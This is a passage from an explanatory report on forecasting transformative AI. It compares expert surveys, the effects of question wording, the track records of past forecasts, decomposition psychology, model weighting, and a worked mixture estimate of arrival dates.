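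The pauses make the forecast harder to check. If 2027 ends without SAR after companies have paused for a total of four months, the forecasters could say that their assumption of no substantial slowdown had failed, and critics could say that four months wasn't substantial. The forecasters could prevent this dispute by stating in advance how many months of delay would count as a substantial slowdown.

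Companies are also more likely to slow down when their models alarm them. The futures in which nobody slows down may therefore be ones in which AI improved less than expected, and looking only at those would make progress seem slower than it would be if companies chose to continue regardless. The August wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", avoids this problem because it assumes companies continue at full speed, whatever their models can do. The November wording is less clear, so a forecaster using it should say whether they are looking only at futures in which nobody slows down or assuming that companies continue regardless.

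## Expert surveys and the wording of the question

The AI Futures Project's members spent months choosing their inputs. In a survey, hundreds of people each give a date directly in about 15 minutes, and they break the question into parts privately or not at all. The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016 and varies the wording at random, so its surveys also test how the structure of a question affects the answers. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human task by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every human job only by 2116.

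### How AI Impacts varied the question

For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

They described full automation in two ways:

- *Tasks.* High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
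- *Occupations.* Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both versions told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. The task question got 1,714 answers, and the occupation question got 774.

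The researchers also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents got three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half got three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave a probability for each. The researchers assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views on average, and a large difference between their dates must come mostly from the question.

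About 15% of the people contacted took part, so the sample may be biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives some evidence of the opposite bias. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others, but they were only 84% as likely as average to respond. The wording of the question has a much larger effect on the results than this difference in response rates.

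### Tasks and occupations

| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the earliest survey, found the same difference among 352 researchers. The difference is also far larger than the effect of news. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by 13 years.

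Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are far apart, but they mention some possibilities. Respondents may not think of jobs as bundles of tasks. Only the task question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". And before answering the occupation question, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they thought likely to be among the last that machines could do.

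The assumption about disruption can't explain much by itself. In the averaged answers, the chance by 2051 is only 20% for every occupation but more than 50% for every task. For disasters alone to account for this gap, researchers would have to believe there is at least a 60% chance of a disaster that stops progress before 2051.

The preliminary questions are a more convincing explanation. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace a particular job until 2100 can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs, whereas a question about "every task" brings no hard case to mind. Spelling out the ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043 similarly made it look less likely. AI Impacts could test this explanation by having some respondents name the hardest task before they give a date for all tasks.

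The survey also included a small decomposition. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their research areas had covered since they started working in them. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 years for every occupation. This is some support for the earlier date, but human-level performance in one area of AI research, such as image recognition, would not be enough to automate an occupation such as surgery.

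### Naming a year or giving a probability

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the individual survey answers from 2023. The table gives the median answer to each question.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
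| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Researchers asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task gave a date 20 years away. Those asked for the chance within a set period gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) with the first wording and 34 years away (2057) with the second.

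The form of the question may directly cause part of this. People asked when the chance will reach 10% must name a year, however doubtful they are. Those asked for the chance within the next ten years can answer 0%, and at least half of them did when asked about occupations.

The effect also appears for nearer milestones, such as automating the work of retail salespeople. Respondents who were given the year 2043 and asked for a probability gave a median of 50%. Among respondents who were asked to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile, later than most answers.

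### From thousands of answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average reaches 50% in 2047.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined result hardly changed.

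The choice between mean and median can greatly change a survey's result. If six out of ten researchers give a milestone a 2% chance by some year and four give it 98%, the mean is about 40% and the median is 2%. If two of the six switch to 98%, the mean rises to about 60% but the median jumps to 98%. Adamczewski found a similar split in opinion about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities close to 0% and another gave probabilities close to 100%, so a 50% average reflects disagreement between the groups more than individual respondents' uncertainty.

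| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculated date for occupations is six years earlier than the published one. The year 2843 comes from respondents who think full automation will take many centuries, if it ever happens. Their answers keep the average below 80% long after most respondents' curves have reached 100%.

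The 2073 in the last row is tentative, because Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average and only moderate confidence in combining the two questions. Adamczewski more strongly recommends showing how much researchers disagree. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski also found that people quote the task date far more often than the occupation date, so most readers have seen only the earlier one.

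Anyone combining a survey with a model therefore has to choose a wording first, and that choice can matter more than how much weight the survey gets. AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough estimates, and the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cautions that most experts don't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks largely the same people new questions every month or so. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts alongside superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

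In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports answers about AGI from April and May 2026. A commercially available AI system counts as AGI if it meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
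- Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave a year, assuming this would happen. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts put the 25% and 75% points at 2039 and 2065.

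People will quote 2050 as the experts' median, but it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the medians gives roughly:

0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. Their median without the assumption is therefore around 2057.

This panel's dates are close to AI Impacts' 2047 mostly by coincidence. LEAP's milestone excludes physical work, requires AI to do only 90% of the tasks in each job, and allows AI to cost more than people. AI Impacts required AI to do every task, including physical ones, at lower cost than people. LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date for a milestone that is much easier on these points, even though they answered two and a half years later and had seen far better AI. Other surveys use different thresholds. The 2019 survey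 behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, required machines to beat only the median paid worker, at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

The same LEAP experts seem to expect transformative AI sooner when the question is about impact. On average they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter even more. Together that is a 35% chance of a change about as large as the ones Karnofsky had in mind when defining transformative AI. Their answers about AGI imply only about 20% by 2039. Both can be right, because AI could transform the world while remaining poor at some office jobs, but each answer alone gives a different impression of what the panel expects.

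Asking whether panelists will agree also causes problems. At the panel's launch, the institute asked what share of panelists would later choose each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 20% of the others to call it rapid, so that 20% isn't the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected, and titotal wrote a full account of the error. The AGI question is less prone to this error because it asks for the probability that a majority agrees, though the date would still be later if the panel were slow to admit that AGI exists.

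### How these groups have done

None of the long-range dates has arrived yet, but many shorter forecasts can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' predictions with about 18 months of results. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and included his own forecasts in the comparison.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
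|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

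Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel, so the typical panelist was further off than he was. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell within his range. The other two forecasts were much too slow. His forecast of $225 billion for leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

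Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal amounts, but when ability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that 10% will become 20%, not 12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures partly support Todd's account. He writes that most people expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's measurement, published on May 8, was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had by then passed only the public's median. Progress was still very fast, since the longest measured horizon had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened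 less than three weeks earlier.

The superforecasters may not keep expecting slower AI progress than the experts, either. In the same survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since the summer of 2025, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by about twice as much as the experts had.

The researchers' worst forecast was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and was still preparing the results in October 2025. Todd reports that more than 1,000 people took part, and that their median date for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. His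 own forecast had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

LEAP's experts had been closer. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at 30%. LEAP's question also counted helping to solve a problem, which may explain some of the difference from AI Impacts' result. LEAP also asked its question some months later.

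Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable. By early September, the website had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as wrong. Those four include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

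The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and its pass-or-fail grading treats something that happens a year late the same as something that never happens. Todd's rule allows for a delay that triples the wait. If the rule also held over longer periods, which nobody has shown, a leader's prediction that AGI is two years away would mean two to six years.

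### From benchmarks to long-range dates

Forecasters who greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress in maths and coding have good reason to expect later milestones sooner too, but the benchmark scores don't determine how much sooner. Suppose that in 2025 someone expected AI to master a benchmark in 2030 and AGI to follow in 2050, and AI then mastered the benchmark in 2026. If the forecaster still expects AGI twenty years after AI masters the benchmark, the AGI date moves to 2046. If the forecaster decides that all progress is five times as fast as expected, the 25 years between 2025 and AGI become five, and the date moves to 2030.

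LEAP's answers about time horizons show how loosely people connect their near-term and later forecasts. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The two medians may belong to different people, and some experts may expect a slowdown. Still, a forecaster whose own answers imply a slowdown should be able to say what will cause it, or else change one of the answers.

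The misses in Todd's table also aren't separate pieces of evidence, because most of them happened for the same reason: the fast trend since 2024 continued. Together they show that forecasters misjudged one trend, not that they misjudge AI in general. Researchers' forecasts haven't always been too late, either. Of 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later expected dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about many of them.

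Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. That result is more relevant to the occupation question than a maths score is, but forecasters with much earlier dates would also have expected it by 2026. Someone who chose 2116 for full automation because of surgery and other physical work could reasonably keep that date even if all their predictions about FrontierMath were wrong. They would need to revise a 2050 date for office work, though, if they chose it because they thought AI would need decades to do original mathematics.

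## The cases compared, and an estimate built from them

The forecast dates run from 2027 to well after 2100, and many are for different events. The table gives each forecast as it stood at publication.

| Case | Milestone | Structure | Most influential input | Median when published | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Training a transformative model becomes affordable | Requirement against supply | Horizon length | About 2050 | AI's help with research |
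| Davidson's priors (2021) | AGI | Chance per trial | Chance of success on the first trial | After 2100 | Everything AI can already do |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | AI can do practically all cognitive tasks | Simulation with feedback | Compute requirement | 2043 | Training data |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) | Cheap AI can do nearly all work, including physical work | Chain of conditions | Cost of running an AGI | None (0.4% by 2043) | Events that could speed AI up |
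| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Every task, or every occupation | Direct judgement | Wording of the question | 2047, or 2116 | Reasons for the answers |
| GATE (2025) | AGI | Simulation with an investment planner | Probably the compute requirement | 2034 | Training data |
| Crox's update of Davidson | Full automation | Davidson's model with newer data | Compute requirement | About 2030 | Training data |
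| AI 2027, trend version (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | Trend extended to a threshold | Whether growth is superexponential | August 2027 | Compute for experiments |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Automated Coder | Trend plus simulation | Shape of the time-horizon trend | Late 2030 | AI's effect on chip production and the economy |
| Kwa's model, from METR (2026) | AI can do 99% of AI research and development | Simulation with eight parameters | Speed of automation | 2032 | Research taste as a separate skill |
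| LEAP panel (2026) | AI outperforms strong professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks | Direct judgement | Whether AGI arrives this century | 2050, if it does | Reasons for the answers |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Filtered simulations and simple trends | How much AI already speeds up progress | 2027 | Deliberate slowdowns |

The dates for *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model use Lifland's inputs. Two other dates aren't strictly medians. Crox's is the mean of his estimates, and GATE's comes from a single run with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project warns that such a run can give a significantly different date from the median of many random draws.

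### Milestone, inputs or structure

The models that use recent measurements give fairly similar dates. GATE, Crox's update, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model all put their milestones between 2030 and 2034. With measured growth rates, Cotra's model gives dates from 2028 to 2040, depending on the horizon length.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models are closely related. Davidson borrowed Cotra's compute requirement, Crox reran Davidson's model, and Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model. All the models also depend on the assumption that enough effective compute will give AI whatever abilities it still lacks, so if that assumption is wrong, they are all wrong.

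Much of the gap between Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate and the others comes from the milestone being forecast, because most of the pair's doubt is about what AGI needs besides the algorithms. A forecaster who expects AI to automate its own research by 2032 could accept their doubts about robots without changing that date.

Changing only a model's inputs has moved some forecasts by a decade. Using Crox's inputs in Davidson's model moved its date for full automation from 2040 to late 2028, while using the superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model more than halved its probability of transformative AI by 2050.

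Changing a model's structure has had smaller but still large effects. Removing AI's help with research from Davidson's best-guess run delays AGI by about six years. Rebuilding the AI Futures Project's model moved its forecast for the superhuman coder five years later, and about three of those years came from the new structure.

A reader can find out why two forecasts disagree by first adjusting both to the same milestone and condition, then running one model with the other's inputs. Any remaining difference must come from the models' structure. The surveys can't be compared this way because they don't record the inputs behind people's answers. In the AI Impacts survey, a change of wording moved the date by 69 years.

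### When splitting a question improves the answer

All the models in the table assume that people judge the parts of the question better than the whole. Psychologists have tested this assumption on quantities whose true values are known.

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Half the students guessed directly. The others estimated quantities such as the population, family size and the share of families with cameras, and the researchers multiplied the answers. Splitting the question gave a worse typical answer in only one of 13 comparisons. On a question about tobacco production, 64% of the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones.

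Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helps mainly with very large and unfamiliar numbers. They recruited 280 people and tested ten questions, four of which are in the table. An error factor of 10 means the typical answer was ten times too high or too low.

| Question | Correct answer | Error factor, direct | Error factor, split |
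|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the answers to five of the six questions about very large numbers and worsened the answers to three of the other four. It worked badly on the question about immigrants because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. They had to answer several hard questions instead of one, and their errors multiplied. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the parts must be easier to estimate than the whole, and that their errors must not all tend in the same direction. For example, multiplying two factors that are each 20% too high gives a product that is 44% too high.

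Timeline models meet these conditions only partly. The growth of training compute is much easier to estimate than the date of TAI, because researchers have measured it for years. The threshold is not much easier to estimate than the date. Lifland and Jurkovic chose time horizons that differed by a factor of 80, and Cotra's compute requirements span more than twenty orders of magnitude. Splitting the question also introduces numbers too large to grasp intuitively, such as 10³⁶ FLOP, even though the final answer is an ordinary number of years.

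However, large errors in a compute requirement matter less than they did in the experiments, because the date depends on the number of orders of magnitude. At the measured growth rate, a requirement a hundred times too high makes the date only about two years too late. Errors in the growth rate matter more. A gap of 6 OOMs takes 5 years to close at 1.2 OOMs a year and 7.5 years at 0.8. Errors in a chain of conditions multiply as they did in the experiments, which is another reason to be wary of the 0.4%.

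Splitting a question also did little to reduce overconfidence. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who answered the split questions expected 33%, but got 9%. A detailed model is therefore not enough reason to narrow a range.

In both studies, the researchers chose how to split the questions, but a timeline forecaster has to do this alone. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who split two questions themselves with 11 who received ready-made parts. Those who split the questions themselves gave worse answers to both, but the groups were too small for the difference to be strong evidence. None of the experiments involved forecasting a new technology, so they are better evidence about when splitting a question helps than about how much it helps with AI.

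### How a list changes the total

A forecaster who splits a question also has to decide which possibilities to name. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Spelling out the ways something could happen usually makes it seem more likely, and spelling out the alternatives makes it seem less likely.

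In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. One group gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other group's list included three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", but they received 69% in total.

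Cotra's "none of these" hypothesis, which she gave 10%, is the same kind of category. Naming some of the possibilities it covers, such as a new design that learns from much less data or a need for detailed simulated worlds, might have raised that figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders named five ways for AGI to be late and none for it to be early, so their list may have lowered their own estimate.

A second experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues is even more relevant to timelines. They asked each of 52 doctors in Tel Aviv to judge the chance of only one outcome for a man who had just had a heart attack.

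| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

A timeline estimate also divides the future into periods. Someone who thinks about only one period, such as the next four years or the 2040s, will probably give it too high a probability. In the hospital study, when there were just two possibilities, surviving the stay or dying during it, the average probabilities added up to 99%. So it helps to ask whether TAI will arrive before or after a given year, with equally detailed reasons for both, and to check that the probabilities for separate periods don't add up to more than 100%.

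The effect can also reverse. In experiments, Wisniewski and co-authors found that people judged an event less likely when its description named an atypical example. A forecaster who illustrates "something delays AI" only with an asteroid impact may therefore think delay less likely than someone who gives no example. Listing common, plausible reasons on both sides is safest.

### Weighting the models

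Epoch AI asked eight staff members how likely each of five models was to be essentially accurate, then used their answers as weights to combine the models in a mixture.

Cotra's model and Davidson's priors received a combined average weight of 0.78. A model of qualitative shifts in economic growth got 0.16, and models based on counting past insights and on simulating a human brain got 0.03 each. The individual weights behind these averages differ greatly. The next table applies two staff members' weights to the five models' published probabilities.

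| Weights | Cotra | Davidson's priors | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member who trusted Cotra's model most | 0.83 | 0.08 | 41% | 68% |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.28 | 29% | 51% |
| Staff member who trusted Cotra's model least | 0.14 | 0.43 | 16% | 33% |

These people worked together and looked at the same five models, yet one would give TAI this century about twice the probability that the other would. Epoch AI's own combined estimates, based on curves fitted to each model, put the probability of TAI at 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100.

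The combined median of 2089 falls in a gap between two groups of models, and none of the models supports that date. Cotra's median is 2052 and the brain-simulation model's is 2064, while the others are after 2100. The combined date therefore depends mostly on how much weight the staff gave each group. Someone using the mixture to plan would do better to look at the two groups separately.

Weighting models this way works only if exactly one of them is right. But Davidson's priors are a starting point, so anyone who finds Cotra's evidence convincing should use it to update them. Averaging the two instead treats a forecast made without that evidence as a competing theory. Epoch AI also scaled each person's weights to add up to 1, which left no probability that all five models are wrong.

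The staff weighted people's forecasts separately, giving the most weight, 0.40, to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, whose median was 2043. The combined median of the human forecasts was 2045, more than forty years earlier than the models'. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters relied on information missing from the models, probably recent progress in machine learning. The models' later dates now look less plausible than the forecasters' dates, which supports using judgment to adjust a model's output. This doesn't show that judgment is better in general, because many of those models left out recent progress on purpose.

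### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, thinks most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

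One of his main reasons is that well-informed people from several fields disagree, so anyone with a narrow range must think that nearly all the others are wrong. The other is that many of these people have broad distributions themselves. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task. But his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050, and he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by 2028, his most likely year.

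Ord notes that in 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians differed widely. This partly answers the objection that much of the disagreement is about definitions and so doesn't justify a broad distribution once the milestone is fixed.

The claim about experts' own ranges has weakened. By August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder was just over three years wide. A narrower range is natural for that milestone because it is easier and nearer, but Lifland's interval for it ran to 2070. Someone who trusts both of them about equally would still have a broad distribution.

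A broad distribution should also respond strongly to evidence. A forecaster might give TAI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Evidence that is four times as likely if TAI arrives by then as if it doesn't should raise that chance to 50%. Being unsure when TAI will arrive is a reason to take findings such as METR's seriously, as long as the forecaster is also unsure how reliable they are.

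#### Planning for several dates at once

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would probably be planning for the wrong one. Ord compares someone who picks a convenient date from the plausible range to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because an eruption is unlikely.

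Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He gives nearly the opposite advice to people who already work on AI risk, because he thinks they may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance that TAI arrives first, so the book's expected value is about 80% of what it would otherwise be.

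Ord acknowledges another advantage of quick projects that this calculation leaves out. He expects many more people to work on AI safety later, so each person's work may be worth more now. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

Plans for later dates also have to suit a different world. By 2035, the leading AI companies, the American government and China's chip industry may all have changed. Ord would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on who is in power today.

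### A worked estimate

The following estimate shows how to combine the cases. All its inputs are illustrative, and someone convinced by the November forecasts would choose much earlier dates.

The milestone is Karnofsky's first test for TAI, which is about doing the work of human scientists. The estimate is conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. It starts at the end of 2026, and "by 2032" means by the end of that year.

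Three models cover different views of how AI might develop. The trend model assumes that recent progress continues and that AI increasingly helps with research. The slower model assumes that power and money limit the growth of compute around 2030, and that AI takes a long time to learn the practical side of science. The third model assumes that current methods stall and gives TAI a constant 1% chance of arriving each year from 2027, about four times the figure from Davidson's calendar-year formula. It also covers the possibility that both other models are badly wrong.

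#### Setting the ranges

The forecaster puts the trend model's 10%, 50% and 90% points at 2029, 2032 and 2040. The 2032 date comes from a gap of 6 OOMs that closes at 1 OOM a year. The 2029 date comes from a gap of only 3 OOMs closing at the same rate, and the 2040 date from a gap of 7 OOMs closing at 0.5 OOMs a year. The slower model's points are 2032, 2040 and 2060.

The trend model's range also has to allow for inputs that move together. If investors lose interest, for example, the growth of chips, staff and algorithms will probably all slow at once.

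Related models also shouldn't be weighted as if they were independent. If Crox's update, *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Model, Kwa's model and Davidson's priors each got 20%, the four that extend recent trends would have 80% of the weight because people had built more models of that kind. It is better to weight each kind of model first and then divide that weight among its versions. Here the trend model gets 60%, the slower model 25% and the constant chance 15%.

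#### Mixing and changing the weights

For 2040, the constant model gives 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%, so the mixture is:

0.60 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 13% ≈ 68%

The table repeats this for two other dates and one other set of weights, assuming the trend model reaches 98% by 2060.

| | By 2032 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Slower model | 10% | 50% | 90% |
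| Constant 1% a year | 6% | 13% | 29% |
| Mixture, weights 60/25/15 | 33% | 68% | 86% |
| Mixture, weights 40/45/15 | 25% | 60% | 84% |

The median of the first mixture is 2035 or 2036, depending on how one draws the curves between the given points, which is three or four years later than the trend model's median. The 10% point moves by only about a year, to 2030, but the 90% point moves from 2040 to 2067 at the earliest. Even if both other models had reached 100% by then, the last 5 percentage points would have to come from the constant model, which takes about forty years to add them.

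Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the trend model to the slower model delays the median by about two years and hardly changes the probability of arrival by 2060. The constant model accounts for about three-quarters of the probability that remains after 2060, so the late end of this estimate depends mostly on that model's 15% weight. The early end depends mostly on the trend model, so either end can be changed without much effect on the other.

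This mixture gives about a 24% chance of TAI by the end of 2031. For Ord's question about slow projects, it implies that a project that takes five years to produce results would keep about three-quarters of its value, and one that takes ten years would keep a little under half.

#### Adjusting the result

The mixture still assumes that nobody slows development down. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays TAI by three years. The chance of arrival by 2032 without a slowdown is 33%, and the chance by 2029 is about 7%, so the overall chance by 2032 is:

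0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 7% ≈ 25%

The chance by 2040 falls much less, from 68% to about 65%, because a three-year delay matters little to someone looking fourteen years ahead.

Adding a further delay for unknown mistakes in the trend model, as forecasters often do, would count the same doubt twice here, because the slower and constant models already represent ways it could be wrong. An adjustment is easier to check when it targets a particular omission. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead thought the model made very long waits between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI too likely, because it left out AI's help with chip development. He therefore capped the wait in each simulated future at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances. He also gave each future a 25% chance of a minimum wait of six months, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. The two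 changes affect opposite ends of the distribution, which a single shift of the median couldn't do.

#### Deciding in advance what would change it

The weights change as time passes, even without other news. The chance of no TAI by the end of 2032 is 50% under the trend model, 90% under the slower model and 94% under the constant model. If 2032 does end without TAI, multiplying these chances by the original weights and rescaling gives new weights of 45%, 34% and 21%. The chance of arrival by 2040 would then be about 53%, down from 68%.

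Other evidence needs a rule for updating the weights, preferably written before the evidence arrives. The forecaster might judge that AI is half as likely to fall short of tripling the speed of research by the end of 2028 under the trend model as under the others. If AI did fall short, the odds on the trend model would drop from 60:40 to 30:40, and its weight from 60% to 43%. Without such a rule, it is easy to explain away a disappointing result or make too much of an exciting one.

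Some evidence affects several inputs by different amounts. Davidson thinks METR's report on Anthropic is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. In this estimate, the report would shorten the time until AI automates AI research by more than it would shorten the time from then until AI automates the rest of science.

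It also matters whether evidence against a trend concerns its level or its slope. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may exist because METR times people who are new to a task and therefore slower than a company's own staff.

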